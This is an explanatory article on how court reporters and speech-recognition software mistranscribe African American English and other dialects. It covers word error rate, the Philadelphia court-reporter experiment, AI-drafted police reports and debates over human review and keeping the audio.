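# Unequal transcription error and its effect on human oversight

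## How speech becomes a record that other people judge

Transcription error is unequal when written records misstate the words of some groups of speakers more often than those of others, or in different ways. This matters when someone makes a decision about a person from text instead of from the person's voice. Appeal judges read trial transcripts, police officers and probation staff work from typed interviews, and doctors use notes that software drafts from consultations. Some employers run recorded job interviews through software that scores the answers. Stenographers produce some of this text, but a growing share comes from automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns recorded speech into text. *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English* (2026), a book chapter on the private transcription services that US courts and lawyers use, found that both human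 transcribers and AI made more mistakes with Black English than with standard English.

### From a voice to a decision

A witness in a police interview might say, "He don't be in that neighborhood," which in African American English means that he isn't usually there.

The sound lasts a couple of seconds and carries stress, pitch and pauses along with the words. A microphone records it, along with any noise in the room. A person or an ASR system then transcribes the recording, though a court stenographer may transcribe the speech live, without a recording. Engineers can think of this step as the perception layer, which turns a raw signal into the text or labels that every later step uses. Next, software may summarize or score the interview. An officer then performs human review, which means checking machine-made text before anyone relies on it. Finally, a prosecutor or judge makes a decision.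 Any score, report or decision based on the transcript rather than the speech is a downstream judgment.

Once a transcript exists, people normally stop using the audio. Summarising software works from the text, so if the transcript has "we" where the witness said "he", the software could correct the error only from the surrounding text. A reviewer could replay the recording but may not be required to. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) say that reviewers may check only the summary in one system, Justice Transcribe, which transcribes and summarises probation meetings for the British Ministry of Justice. The ministry publishes the number of meetings and an estimate of the time saved, but no accuracy figures.

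Jones and Kalbfeld's blog post *Testifying While Black* (2019) explains that whatever the court reporter writes down becomes the official record of what the witness said. Lawyers then use transcripts in cross-examination and appeals. An appeal judge who reads a fluent sentence has little reason to request the recording, if one exists.

Transcripts also leave out signs of unclear speech that a listener would notice. Harrington and colleagues ran CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, on recordings of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester. In 69 places, the three linguists could not reliably make out the words. The software printed words as ordinary text for 57 of those places and skipped the other twelve without marking a gap.

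### Dialect, accent and African American English

An accent differs from other varieties of a language only in pronunciation, while a dialect also has its own grammar and vocabulary. The University of Sheffield's *Dialectology* page draws much the same distinction. The two cause different problems for transcription. An accent changes how a familiar word sounds. Harrington and colleagues cite a West Yorkshire speaker whose "a bit of dessert" was transcribed by a speech recogniser as "a bit of Giza". The grammar is standard, so pronunciation probably caused the error. A dialect can also order or omit words in ways the transcriber has seldom met.

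African American English (AAE) is a dialect in this sense. Some sources call it African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or African American Language. Some African Americans speak it natively and others as a second variety, according to the *Survey chapter* on AAE in an online atlas of pidgin and creole languages, and it varies by region around a shared core. ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, a University of Oregon resource, stresses that its differences from other American English follow systematic rules and are not mistakes. Three of these differences come up often in research on transcription.

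Habitual "be" marks something that happens repeatedly. "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, whether or not she is singing now, and the negative is "Sue don't be singing". So the witness who says "He don't be in that neighborhood" is denying that that person is usually there, although this is weaker than an alibi for a particular night.

The null copula is the absence of "is" or "are", as in "She happy". *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) explains that speakers drop only the present-tense forms, never "was" or "were", and only where mainstream English would allow a contraction. A listener who knows this rule can therefore infer the tense from the missing word. "He finna shoot me" can only mean that he is about to shoot me. Yet The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Are Philly court reporters accurate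 with black dialect?* reports that a federal appeals judge who listened to a 911 call containing those words argued, in a 2007 dissent, that nobody could know whether they referred to the present or the past.

Speakers who reduce final consonants pronounce "test" as "tes'" and "cold" as "col'". They do this more often when the next word starts with a consonant. Many other varieties of English also have this feature, at different rates. It can remove grammatical information, because "guessed" without its last sound is "guess", but Mojarad and Tang note that speakers keep past-tense endings more often than the final consonants of words like "wind".

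### How recognisers choose words

Until a few years ago, recognisers treated transcription as a search through possible word sequences. *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) sets out the method. The system converts the audio into a series of measurements, X, and looks for the word sequence Y that is most probable given X. By Bayes' rule, that is the sequence with the highest value of

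P(X | Y) × P(Y)

The first term comes from an acoustic model, which estimates how well the sounds fit the words. The second comes from a language model, which estimates how likely the words are without considering the sounds. Developers train the language model on large amounts of text, so it assigns a higher probability to word sequences that were common in that text.

This can go wrong. Suppose a speaker says "he a pastor", and the sounds fit those words four times better than they fit "he's a pastor", but the language model gives "he's a pastor" ten times the probability. The product then favours "he's a pastor" by 2.5 to 1, so the transcript gains an "is" that the speaker never pronounced. This error is harmless, but a similar error with other words might not be.

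In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) took the phrase "he a pastor" from an interview and measured how predictable it was to GPT-2, a public language model, because the models inside commercial recognisers were not readily available. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step. "He a pastor" scored 305 and "he's a pastor" 67, while "where they from?" scored 570 and "where are they from?" 20. These were only a few illustrative phrases, however. Across all the recordings, the language models predicted Black speakers' words somewhat better than white speakers', and Koenecke and colleagues attributed the difference in error rates mainly to the recognisers' acoustic models.

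Newer recognisers replace the separate models with a single network that generates text. The best-known example is Whisper, which OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet. The network encodes the sound and then produces the transcript piece by piece, predicting each piece from the audio and the text it has already produced. (Some modern systems, such as wav2vec 2.0, instead map sound straight to letters and often run with no separate language model.) Whisper has no separate P(Y) that an engineer could inspect, but it learned from its training transcripts which words tend to follow which. That knowledge influences its output much as the old language model did, probably most strongly where the speech is faint, fast or unfamiliar.

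In the recordings from Bradford and Leicester, "for long time" was transcribed as "for a long time". When a man said "I were like- just messing about", the transcript read "I don't like just messing about", replacing his non-standard grammar with a negation. *Kid-Whisper* (2023), a study of children's speech, attributes similar errors to Whisper's decoder, the half of the network that writes the text, because the language model inside it struggles with unusual grammar. A network that generates text can also produce hallucinated text, fluent words that nobody spoke.

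These systems favour ordinary English, so many of their mistakes look like ordinary English. Harrington and colleagues sorted every substituted word or phrase by hand and found that 26.5 per cent made sense in context and resembled the sounds on the tape, yet changed the meaning. The three linguists acknowledge that the sorting was subjective, and it covers only one system and thirteen speakers. Still, a proofreader without the audio would have no evidence that words like these were errors.

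### Word error rate

Researchers score a transcript against a reference transcript, a careful human version of the same speech. The standard measure is word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words in the reference transcript.

The sentence about the neighborhood comes from an experiment in which Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Testifying While Black*, tested working Philadelphia court reporters. One of them took it down as "We going to be in this neighborhood". Lined up word by word, the two versions look like this:

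| Reference | he | don't | – | be | in | that | neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | we | going | to | be | in | this | neighborhood |
| Error | substitution | substitution | insertion | | | substitution | |

Three substitutions and one insertion make four errors. The reference has six words, so the WER is 4/6, or 0.67. WER can exceed 1. For example, a recogniser that turns "summer's" into "some of us" makes one substitution and two insertions against a single reference word, which gives a WER of 3.

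A score of 0.67 is terrible, but it doesn't show how the transcript changed the meaning of the testimony. The transcript changed "he" to "we", which makes the statement about a group that includes the speaker, and "that" to "this", which changes the place. It also turned a habit into a plan, and a denial that someone frequents a neighborhood into an announcement of going there. Each is a consequential error, meaning one that changes who did what, when, where, or whether it happened.

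WER gives consequential errors no extra weight. If someone says "I'm gonna go" and the transcript has "I'm going to go", a literal word count finds one substitution and one insertion against three words, which is 0.67 again, with nothing lost. Careful researchers remove such differences first (Koenecke and colleagues changed "gonna" to "going to" before scoring). They can't remove the opposite problem. Consider this twenty-word statement:

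*I told the officer that I was not at the house on Friday night when my cousin took the car.*

Deleting "not" gives a WER of 1/20, or 5 per cent, and so does deleting the last "the". Harrington and colleagues give a WER of about 4.4 per cent for the best systems on a public leaderboard, so by this measure the transcript without "not", which places the speaker at the house, is almost as accurate as the output of those systems.

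In *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians compared 298 pairs of patient utterances, one version correct and the other from a commercial speech recogniser. They judged whether someone reading only the recogniser's version would have misunderstood the patient's condition. Word error rate (WER) tracked their ratings poorly, as did measures designed to compare meaning. The clinicians agreed on 79 per cent of the pairs before discussing the rest. They mostly disagreed over whether an error had no impact or a minimal one, so it is somewhat unclear even to experts which errors are consequential.

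One remedy is to count the dangerous errors separately. *Beyond WER* (2026), a test of software that drafts clinical notes, reports a negation error rate. This is the percentage of consultations in which at least one clinically relevant item flips between present and absent, as when "no fever" becomes "fever". A single flip in a thousand-word consultation adds 0.001 to its WER, but the whole consultation counts as a failure on the negation measure.

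Some transcription errors change the meaning of a statement without raising the word error rate (WER). In October 2017 the Louisiana Supreme Court turned down the appeal of a man whose words to the police were written down as "Why don't you just give me a lawyer dog". One justice called "lawyer dog" ambiguous and found no clear request for counsel, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. A comma before "dog" would have made clear that the man was addressing the officer. Scoring software usually strips out punctuation before it compares transcripts, so WER would not have counted the missing comma.

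### Equal and unequal error

Any of these errors can hurt the person it happens to. They can also distort comparisons between people if they affect some groups more than others.

An employer might use software to count how many of twenty desired points each applicant mentions. If two applicants mention all twenty and transcription garbles one point in ten for everyone, both score 18. If it instead garbles one in twenty for the first applicant's dialect and three in twenty for the second's, they score 19 and 17. With a pass mark of 18, only the first applicant passes, and the difference in scores comes entirely from transcription.

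Real errors are less evenly spread than that, so some people will lose more than others by chance, even when two groups have the same error rate. Over many interviews, though, both groups lose about the same amount on average, so the comparison between them is still valid. Unequal error, whose rate or kind differs between groups, lowers one group's average more than the other's, and a larger sample only measures this false difference more precisely.

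"Kind" belongs in that definition because two groups can have the same WER even if the transcripts omit filler words for one group and pronouns and negations for the other. Earlier work that Harrington and colleagues summarise suggests that such differences exist. Errors for speakers with a standard southern British accent were mostly deletions. For West Yorkshire speakers, most errors were substitutions, mainly of content words, so their transcripts more often contained words they had never said.

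## Four views of where the problem lies

People who agree that transcripts misstate some speakers more than others still disagree about what to fix. Many engineers would fix the recogniser. Companies that sell report-writing software to the police rely on the officer who signs the report. Court administrators point to hearings that leave no transcript. Civil liberties groups want agencies to keep the recording so someone can check the text against it.

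### More varied speech and better models

A recogniser learns to match sounds to words from recorded examples. If it was trained on few examples of a dialect, it will tend to do badly on that dialect, and the obvious remedy is to collect more and retrain it. Koenecke and colleagues attributed most of the gap they found to acoustic models, and urged developers to gather more AAE speech and more speech in regional and non-native accents. AAE follows regular rules, so a model trained on enough of it should learn it.

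Adalat AI, an Indian nonprofit that makes courtroom transcription software, offers its own tool as an example and says it tuned the software to legal vocabulary and Indian pronunciations, "ensuring accuracy and relevancy". According to ThePrint's *4000 Indian courts have done away with typing*, the first trials in Kerala went badly because the software could not fully handle Malayalam and produced transcripts full of errors. The developers released an updated Malayalam version, which the state's courts then adopted. In several states, they also brought in native speakers where accuracy depended on regional dialect. ThePrint does not compare accuracy across dialects before and after these changes, so the episode shows that developers can make a bad recogniser usable, but not that they made it equally accurate for all dialects.

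A developer who retrains the recogniser may prevent an error in every court that uses it, whereas a reviewer who corrects "we" to "he" fixes only one transcript. General progress in AI also helps. In *Transcribing trust*, Parker (2025) wrote that newer foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind much recent AI, have made speech recognition far more accurate and flexible. Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI.

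Better accuracy on average doesn't guarantee a smaller gap, though. Suppose a new model cuts errors from 20 per hundred words to 14 for one group and from 10 to 4 for another. Both groups get better transcripts, but the first still has ten more errors per hundred words, and its error rate is now three and a half times the second group's, up from twice. The claim that engineering will solve the problem therefore needs evidence that the difference is shrinking.

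### A person who reads and signs

Axon sells Draft One, which drafts police reports from body camera audio. Axon calls its approach "officer-in-the-loop". An officer must review the draft, fill in missing details and sign that the report is accurate before submitting it. Axon also says that it tested the product for racial bias, and that officers can view the draft beside the transcript and the original footage. It argues that Draft One is only the next step for the many officers who already phone in their reports and sign the typed version afterwards.

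This view has considerable merit. The officer was there and, unlike an appeal judge, may remember that the witness said "he" and not "we". Officers also have a strong motive to read carefully, because a defence lawyer can question them about every sentence they sign. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, warned police in a memo that an officer who testifies that a faulty report is accurate "will be proven wrong" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*).

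Software that drafts clinical notes usually divides the work in the same way. The doctor who held the consultation edits and signs the draft, and should know whether the patient reported or denied a fever. British social workers are likewise accountable for how they use AI tools, even though they lack training and guidance, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026).

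The value of a signature depends on what the signer checks the text against. The officer may rely only on memory if nobody insists on replaying the footage. At a court in Ohio, the court reporter reads the machine's draft while listening to the recording. "Nothing is certified straight from AI," Judge Andrew Ballard told Court News Ohio. In Kerala, witnesses read their statements on a screen in the witness box before signing, Elets eGov reports. Witnesses know best what they meant, but this check helps only those who read well and are willing to correct a court.

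Axon's precedent is weaker than it looks, because an officer who phones in a report is checking a typist's version of the officer's own words. Draft One also transcribes suspects, victims and bystanders, whose dialect the officer may not share and whose exact words the officer may not remember. In a Federation of American Scientists memo, a researcher who ran a project on AI police reports at Carnegie Mellon University accepts that errors in a first draft do no harm if the officer finds and rewrites them. But subtle mistakes in somebody else's text are hard to spot, and few officers have practised looking for them. The researcher therefore wants officers to be taught which kinds of mistake these tools make, and wants that training tested.

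### The record that courts already have

Courts can seldom choose a perfect transcript over a machine one. According to California Courts' *Shortage of Court Reporters in California*, roughly 71 per cent of the state's 4.2 million or so family, probate and larger civil hearings between April 2023 and March 2026 had no verbatim record. The courts need another 458 full-time reporters, and nearly half of the state's active reporter licences are at least thirty years old. Hiring a private reporter for a trial costs a litigant an average of $3,300 a day.

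In *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Superior Court*, Chief Justice Guerrero (2026) explained that people with no record of their trial will often lose appeals that have merit, because appeal courts presume that the trial judge was right and the person appealing must show otherwise from the record. In August 2026 the California Supreme Court ordered trial courts to provide a record for civil litigants who ask for one and cannot afford a private reporter, by audio recording if no reporter is available. The two legal aid organisations that brought the case argued that the judges did not need to decide whether recording was "better or worse" than a reporter, because their clients were getting neither.

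That case concerned sound recording rather than speech recognition, but people who favour machine transcripts reason in much the same way. Stanford Law School's *Adalat AI* (2025) reports that 90 per cent of Indian courts have no stenographers, so judges write testimony out by hand. One judge in Patna told ThePrint that colleagues sometimes sent him photographs of his handwritten depositions to ask what he had written. Bar and Bench's *Kerala High Court mandates all courts in State to adopt AI tool* (2025) describes how presiding judges in Kerala wrote down each witness's testimony, dictated it or had a typist record it before the High Court made Adalat AI the standard method from November 2025. A witness's dialect could get lost that way too. The Philadelphia court reporter who transcribed "He don't be in that neighborhood" as a statement about a plan was also human, so a court that adopts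 a recogniser isn't necessarily replacing an equal record with an unequal one.

In Britain, the complaint is about the price of court transcripts. Victims have paid hundreds and sometimes thousands of pounds for them, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims*. In April 2026 the ministry announced a study of whether Justice Transcribe, the tool it uses for probation meetings, could produce court transcripts more cheaply and still meet the required accuracy standards. Texas lawyers already have more freedom to use AI transcription. The state's supreme court ruled on 4 December 2026 that certified reporters need not prepare the transcripts of depositions (sworn interviews taken before trial) and that judges may not ban AI transcription of depositions outright, according to ABA Journal's *Texas Supreme Court clears way for AI deposition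 transcripts* (2026).

Court reporters dispute the baseline. Their organisations told the California judges that poor management and funding choices had partly caused the shortage. They said it would ease with new recruits, including voice writers, who need much less training than shorthand reporters. Several reporters also said that courtroom microphones miss some speakers and leave long stretches unintelligible. If the reporters are right, the fair comparison is with a properly staffed court. The American reporters' association, NCRA (2024), also objects that AI takes "care, custody, and control" of the record away from the officer responsible for it. This objection resembles Axon's own principle that a named person must answer for the text.

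A transcript with errors can also do harm that a missing one can't. An appeal judge with no transcript knows that something is missing, but a judge who reads a fluent, false admission has no warning that it is wrong. Whether a machine transcript is better than none therefore depends partly on whether anyone can still check the recording.

### Keeping the audio and measuring the transcription

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, examined public records about Draft One and concluded that nobody can meaningfully audit the software, largely because it does not keep its first drafts. EFF gives the example of a person who says "yeah" throughout a conversation to show they are listening, which the software might treat as agreement or even a confession. If the finished report contains an admission, a defence lawyer can't tell from the report whether the speaker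 made it, the software inferred it or the officer added it.

An Axon executive has compared this to an officer who writes a report on a word processor and has no duty to save every version. EFF replies that the comparison leaves out one author, Axon's software, which writes the first version of a Draft One report.

Stanley (2024), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, ties the case against AI-drafted reports to dialect. Speech recognisers do worse on AAE, and a language model then turns their transcript into a narrative, which may compound the errors. Stanley expects many of these errors to survive the officer's review, even though the officer was there. The officer's memory is separate evidence from the recording, but memory is malleable, and an officer who reads a draft made from the recording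 may come to remember what the draft says, including its errors, and so fail to catch them.

Researchers who audit these systems add that transcription should be tested separately, because a bias test that starts from finished transcripts cannot detect words the recogniser has already lost. Harrington and colleagues had to go back to the recordings to find which words the software had replaced with plausible ones. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes that the US Justice Department test each police product independently, and that police departments look into routine audits, such as the monthly comparison of reports with footage that police in Boulder tried. The concern in Britain extends to social care. CARE (2026), a Christian charity, quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's warning about "harmful inaccuracies being incorporated into official documents", and *Scribe and prejudice?*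 (Parker, 2026) calls for regulation, testing and guidance.

Keeping more material has drawbacks. Recordings of closed hearings are sensitive, and an Axon manager quoted by EFF said the company avoids storing drafts because they would create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. EFF, however, sees disclosure as the reason to keep the drafts.

### Which of these views are compatible

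Most of these views are compatible, if nobody insists that one remedy is enough. Koenecke and colleagues wanted broader training data, and also wanted developers to measure their progress regularly and publish it. Parker thinks that recognisers have improved greatly but still asks for testing. The Ohio court adopted speech recognition because transcript requests were overwhelming its reporter, and it has her listen to the recording before she certifies anything. Katie Wheatley, a lawyer quoted by New Law Journal, welcomed cheaper British transcripts "provided they are accurate" and expected the government's study to look at how to verify that. *LA County courts are making it easier to request recordings* (Dangelantonio, 2026) reports that people in certain cases who have no official reporter and can't afford a private one can now request an official audio record. Such a record eases the shortage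 of reporters and preserves the speech.

Even the ACLU would accept some automatic transcription by the police. Stanley suggests that officers could dictate their own accounts for a computer to transcribe, as long as the department keeps the audio. The King County prosecutors refuse AI-written reports for now but hope to rely on them soon.

The main conflict is between Axon and EFF. Axon holds that an officer's review makes it unnecessary to keep the draft, while EFF holds that without the draft nobody can know whether the review works. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from people having different institutions in mind. If a police force turns down Draft One, an officer still writes the report, but a California family court that turns down recording may have no record. Somebody could consistently oppose police use of Draft One and support recording in family court.

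### Five disputed questions

Evidence could settle much of the rest. The four views part on these questions:

1. **How well do human transcribers record dialect?** If trained reporters do it well, machines are a gain mainly where there is no reporter. If they do it badly, the human record is a poor standard to defend.
2. **Does dialect cause the machine gap?** Groups of speakers can also differ in their microphones, background noise and speaking speed. More AAE training data would do little about a bad microphone.
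3. **Is the gap closing?** A court that expects equal accuracy within a year or two might reasonably wait for it. One that sees only the average improving has no such reason.
4. **Do the errors alter judgments?** Readers may recover the meaning of a garbled sentence from its context, in which case even a large gap could do little damage. A small gap could decide cases if it falls on words like "not".
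5. **Do reviewers catch the errors?** Axon's case depends on this more than on anything else. If officers miss errors that matter, their signatures make them responsible for the text without making it any more accurate.

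## How accurately human transcribers record dialect

Court reporters are certified for accuracy, and courts treat their transcripts as the record. The fullest evidence on how well they record African American English (AAE) comes from an experiment in Philadelphia, in which one reporter transcribed "He don't be in that neighborhood" as "We going to be in this neighborhood".

### The Philadelphia experiment

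Jones and Kalbfeld, working with the lawyer Ryan Hancock and the linguist Robin Clark, tested 27 reporters, a third of the city's official court reporters. Nine native speakers of AAE from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech. The researchers chose the sentences to cover 13 features of the dialect, such as habitual "be" and the null copula, separately and in combination.

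For each sentence, the reporters heard a warning tone, the sentence twice and then ten seconds of silence. In that time they wrote the sentence down and paraphrased it in "classroom English". All the reporters said the sound was better than they were used to in court, and they often spent the last five seconds waiting. The 27 reporters each transcribed 83 sentences, producing 2,241 transcriptions.

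On average, the reporters got 82.9 per cent of the words right and 59.5 per cent of the sentences entirely right. None of them reached 95 per cent on either measure. Errors changed the content of what the speaker was saying in 31 per cent of the 2,241 transcriptions, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Study shows court reporters transcribe testimony by African Americans incorrectly* (2019). That is roughly three in four of the transcriptions that contained any error. Jones and Kalbfeld describe these changes in content as changes to who, what, when or where.

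Pennsylvania's 95 per cent certification standard counts words, so it cannot be compared directly with the 59.5 per cent, which counts whole sentences. A reporter who got 95 per cent of words right, with mistakes scattered at random, would get only about 74 per cent of six-word sentences completely right. The Philadelphia reporters got 82.9 per cent of words right, which by the same calculation would give about 32 per cent. But they got 59.5 per cent of sentences right, and the sentences that Jones and Kalbfeld quote are mostly five to nine words long, so the mistakes were probably bunched, with many sentences perfect and others badly garbled.

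Someone with a 95 per cent certificate can score 82.9 because certification tests do not measure how well candidates transcribe non-standard dialects, as Jones, Kalbfeld and their colleagues point out. Certifying organisations require 95 or 98 per cent accuracy, but their tests mostly use the speech of lawyers and judges. According to Vice, candidates are tested on speed, punctuation, spelling, and medical and legal jargon in standard English. *More Than What Meets the Ear* (Alger, 2021), a law student's article on AAE in court, adds that reporters must take down more than 200 words a minute but need no proficiency in any other dialect. A certificate therefore shows that a reporter can probably keep up with fast, technical speech in standard English, but it is very little evidence of how accurately they would transcribe a witness who speaks AAE.

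The reporters did even worse at paraphrasing, though Jones and Kalbfeld give inconsistent figures. They write in one place that reporters failed to paraphrase accurately 77 per cent of the time, and in another that reporters got 33 per cent right, which would mean 67 per cent wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer also reported 67 per cent wrong.

Court reporters don't have to paraphrase, however, and the experiment found no strong link between paraphrasing and transcribing accurately. Some reporters transcribed a sentence perfectly but misunderstood it, and a few understood it but transcribed it wrongly. The paraphrase scores are more worrying for what they suggest about lawyers and judges, who have to interpret transcripts. *Black English for Lawyers* (Walker, 2025) gives the example of a man on trial for an attempted crime who had said "I was tryna break in, but I decided against it". In AAE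 that probably means he intended to break in, not that he made an attempt, so a lawyer could misread even a perfect transcript.

### What the reporters got wrong

Jones and colleagues attribute the errors to a mixture of AAE grammar, its sound patterns, and local accents that differ because Philadelphia is residentially segregated. Some of the results are easy to recognise as mistakes, and some are not:

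| What the speaker said | What a reporter wrote |
|---|---|
| He don't eat meat | He's bindling me |
| Mark sister friend been got married | Wallets is the friend big |
| He a delivery man | he's Larry, man |
| That cop partner been got transferred | That cop partner, Ben, got transferred |

The first two are nonsense, so any reader would suspect an error. The Inquirer reported that the researchers classed 11 per cent of transcriptions as gibberish. "Ben" is more dangerous because the sentence still makes sense. Stressed "been" puts an event well in the past, so the speaker meant that the officer's partner had transferred a good while ago. The court reporter heard this unfamiliar grammatical marker as a name, so the transcript includes a name the speaker never said and omits that the transfer happened long ago.

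Some reporters' squeamishness about writing the N-word caused another error. AAE speakers can use the word to refer to themselves, and one of the test sentences used it that way to mean "I got home a long time ago". One transcription read "He got home", which is about someone else and gives no indication of when it happened.

Some changes to dialect are deliberate. Alger argues that judges and lawyers expect court reporters to "clean up" speech that seems ungrammatical. Reporters then replace dialect with its nearest standard equivalent, which can remove information about time that the speaker meant to give. Readers can rarely tell from a transcript alone whether the reporter misheard a word or changed it on purpose.

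The reporter's own race also made little difference to accuracy. The seven black reporters, about a quarter of the sample, did not transcribe significantly better than their white colleagues, though seven people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Gender, education and years in the job had no significant effect either. Accounts of the black reporters' performance disagree about the details. The Inquirer reported that they paraphrased better and made fewer mistakes with syntax, whereas Jones and Kalbfeld found weak evidence that they coped better with the accents but still struggled with the grammar. A reporter of the same race as a witness does not necessarily speak the same dialect. Many black reporters made a point of telling the researchers that they "don't speak like that", and one white reporter got stressed "been" right every time.

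### How far the result applies to real courtrooms

Terry and Keating (2019), the presidents of the national and Pennsylvania court reporters' associations, objected that the experiment did not test reporters as they work in court. There, a reporter can interrupt an unclear witness, the court can engage an interpreter, and the participants can check the live transcript.

This objection is fair for nonsensical transcriptions, because a reporter who had just typed "He's bindling me" would know to ask. It is weaker for errors like "We going to be in this neighborhood", because people seldom query a sentence that makes sense. Many of the reporters tested also said they felt discouraged from seeking clarification, even though under Philadelphia's protocols they should do so when in doubt.

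The missing context probably made the test harder than transcribing in court, where a reporter who had heard a witness describe one man for ten minutes would be less likely to write "we". The loud recordings, the repetition and the pauses made the test easier. Nobody has measured which effect was larger.

The sentences were also harder than average, because the researchers picked them for their AAE features. Ordinary testimony from an AAE speaker includes many short answers without these features, such as "yes", "no" and "on Friday", so the 31 per cent figure is not an estimate of how much AAE testimony courts get wrong.

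The study's most serious limitation is its lack of a matched control. All nine speakers spoke AAE, and the researchers compared the results with the certification standard, not with the same reporters' scores on mainstream English under the same conditions. If the reporters had scored 90 per cent on isolated mainstream sentences, the dialect would account for about seven points of the shortfall instead of twelve. The experiment shows convincingly that these reporters often failed to record AAE accurately, but not how much better they would have done with other speakers. It also covers only one city.

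### A jail call and a murder trial

Researchers have studied police transcripts less than court reporters' work. Rickford and King (2016), in *Language and Linguistics on Trial*, checked the police transcript of a jail call that an African American suspect made in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2015. The suspect said, "He come tell (me) bout I'm gonna take the TV." The transcript read "??? I'm gonna take the TV".

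In AAE, "come" before another verb can express indignation, and the words after "bout" in this sentence report what somebody said. The sentence means roughly "He had the nerve to tell me I'm gonna take the TV". "I" might refer to the other man, who was announcing his own plan, or to the suspect, whom the other man was accusing. Either way, the suspect was repeating someone else's claim. Without the opening clause, the suspect seems to be saying that he himself plans to take a television.

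The transcriber marked the gap, so a careful reader could have checked the recording. But every word after the question marks is correct, and a prosecutor who quoted only the transcribed words would turn a complaint into an admission.

Rickford and King found other errors in the same call that the police had not marked. "They done tore that room up" became "They just tore that room up", which replaces a marker of completion with a claim that the event was recent. "I'm fitna be admitted", meaning "I'm about to be admitted", became "I'm fit to be admitted". Rickford and King suspect that the short words AAE speakers put before a verb to mark time or attitude often cause such mistakes. That fits the Philadelphia results, but they chose these examples themselves, and a handful of errors from one call can't show how common such mistakes are.

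Rickford and King were mainly interested in Rachel Jeantel, a friend of Trayvon Martin, the Florida teenager whom George Zimmerman shot dead in 2012. She was on the phone with Martin until moments before the shooting and became the prosecution's leading witness at Zimmerman's trial. According to a student opinion piece by Kim (2022) that draws on the linguists' work, when Jeantel was asked whether she could hear who was yelling "Get off!", she answered, "I could, an' it was Trayvon," but the transcript had "I couldn't hear Trayvon". Jones listened separately to the tape of her deposition and also concluded that the transcript misquoted her.

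Transcription errors don't explain the verdict, though, because the jurors heard Jeantel in person for nearly six hours and had little or no access to the written record. One juror found her "hard to understand" and "not credible", and another recalled that nobody mentioned her in more than 16 hours of deliberation. Rickford and King attribute this largely to unfamiliarity with her dialect and to prejudice, neither of which a more accurate transcript would have changed.

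Her testimony also partly supports Terry and Keating. The court reporter interrupted her twice in quick succession, first over the phrase "second later", and Jeantel repeated herself each time. Interrupting worked there because the reporter realised something was unclear.

### "He finna shoot me"

In *United States v. Arnold* (2007), Sixth Circuit judges disagreed about what a 911 caller had said, even though they had a recording. Tamica Gordon called in September 2002 and reported that her mother's boyfriend, Joseph Arnold, had pulled a pistol on her. Prosecutors charged Arnold, who had a murder conviction, with illegally possessing a gun. Gordon did not appear at the trial, so prosecutors played her call.

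US courts normally exclude statements made outside court, but make an exception for an "excited utterance". The speaker must still be under the stress of a startling event and must not have had time to invent a story. It therefore helped the prosecution if Gordon meant that Arnold was about to shoot her, not that he had been about to earlier.

The trial judge listened to the tape five times and heard "he's fixing to shoot me". On appeal, Judge Moore listened to it repeatedly and heard "I guess he finna shoot me". Her dissent called any choice between past and present tense "sheer guesswork" because the sentence had no "is" or "was". But AAE speakers never drop "was", so the sentence she heard was in the present tense, which the trial judge's version preserved. Moore misunderstood the sentence even though she may have heard its words more accurately than the trial judge did.

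Grammar does not fully establish the timing, however, because people often tell stories about the past in the present tense. Rickford and King allow for this when they analyse missing verbs in Jeantel's testimony. Gordon's surrounding verbs were in the past tense, as in Arnold "went in the house and got a pistol". Later in her dissent, Moore used those verbs to argue that Gordon was reporting past events and not an ongoing emergency, which is a better argument than the one about the missing verb.

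The opinion does not support Jones and Kalbfeld's claim that the appeal depended on whether "finna" is a word. The majority accepted the trial judge's version, partly because Arnold had never challenged it. It also said that "finna" would make no difference, since Gordon was still afraid of a shooting that had not happened, and it upheld the conviction. The missing "is" mattered only to the dissent, which three other judges joined.

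The two opinions also differ on an easier part of the call. Gordon and Arnold "got into it" in the majority's version and "got in a throw-up" in Moore's. If the court had received only a transcript, none of the judges would have known that the wording was open to dispute.

### Other varieties of English

Rickford and King collected similar errors from other countries. An Aboriginal witness in central Australia referred to "Charcoal Jack, properly his father". In Aboriginal English, "properly" distinguishes a biological father from his brothers, whom people may also call father. The official transcript had "probably his father", which made a definite statement sound uncertain.

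In Britain, a bystander who spoke Jamaican Creole told the police that on hearing shots, "mi drap a groun", meaning "I fell to the ground". The transcript read "I drop the gun". An interpreter caught the error by checking the transcript against the recording before it did any harm.

These individual cases can't give an error rate, but they do show that the problem isn't limited to AAE or to American reporters. Jones's team planned to test Appalachian English next. Results may well differ for people who speak English as a second language, because their errors and accents vary with their first language. The Philadelphia experiment included no such speakers.

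The Jamaican case might suggest that courts should provide interpreters. England does so for Jamaican Patois, although some police officers resist because they say they can understand most of what a speaker says. The rule for US federal courts covers only people who speak mainly "a language other than English". An anonymous court reporter told Rickford and King that they often wanted to stand up in court and scream for an "Ebonics interpreter" (Ebonics is another name for AAE).

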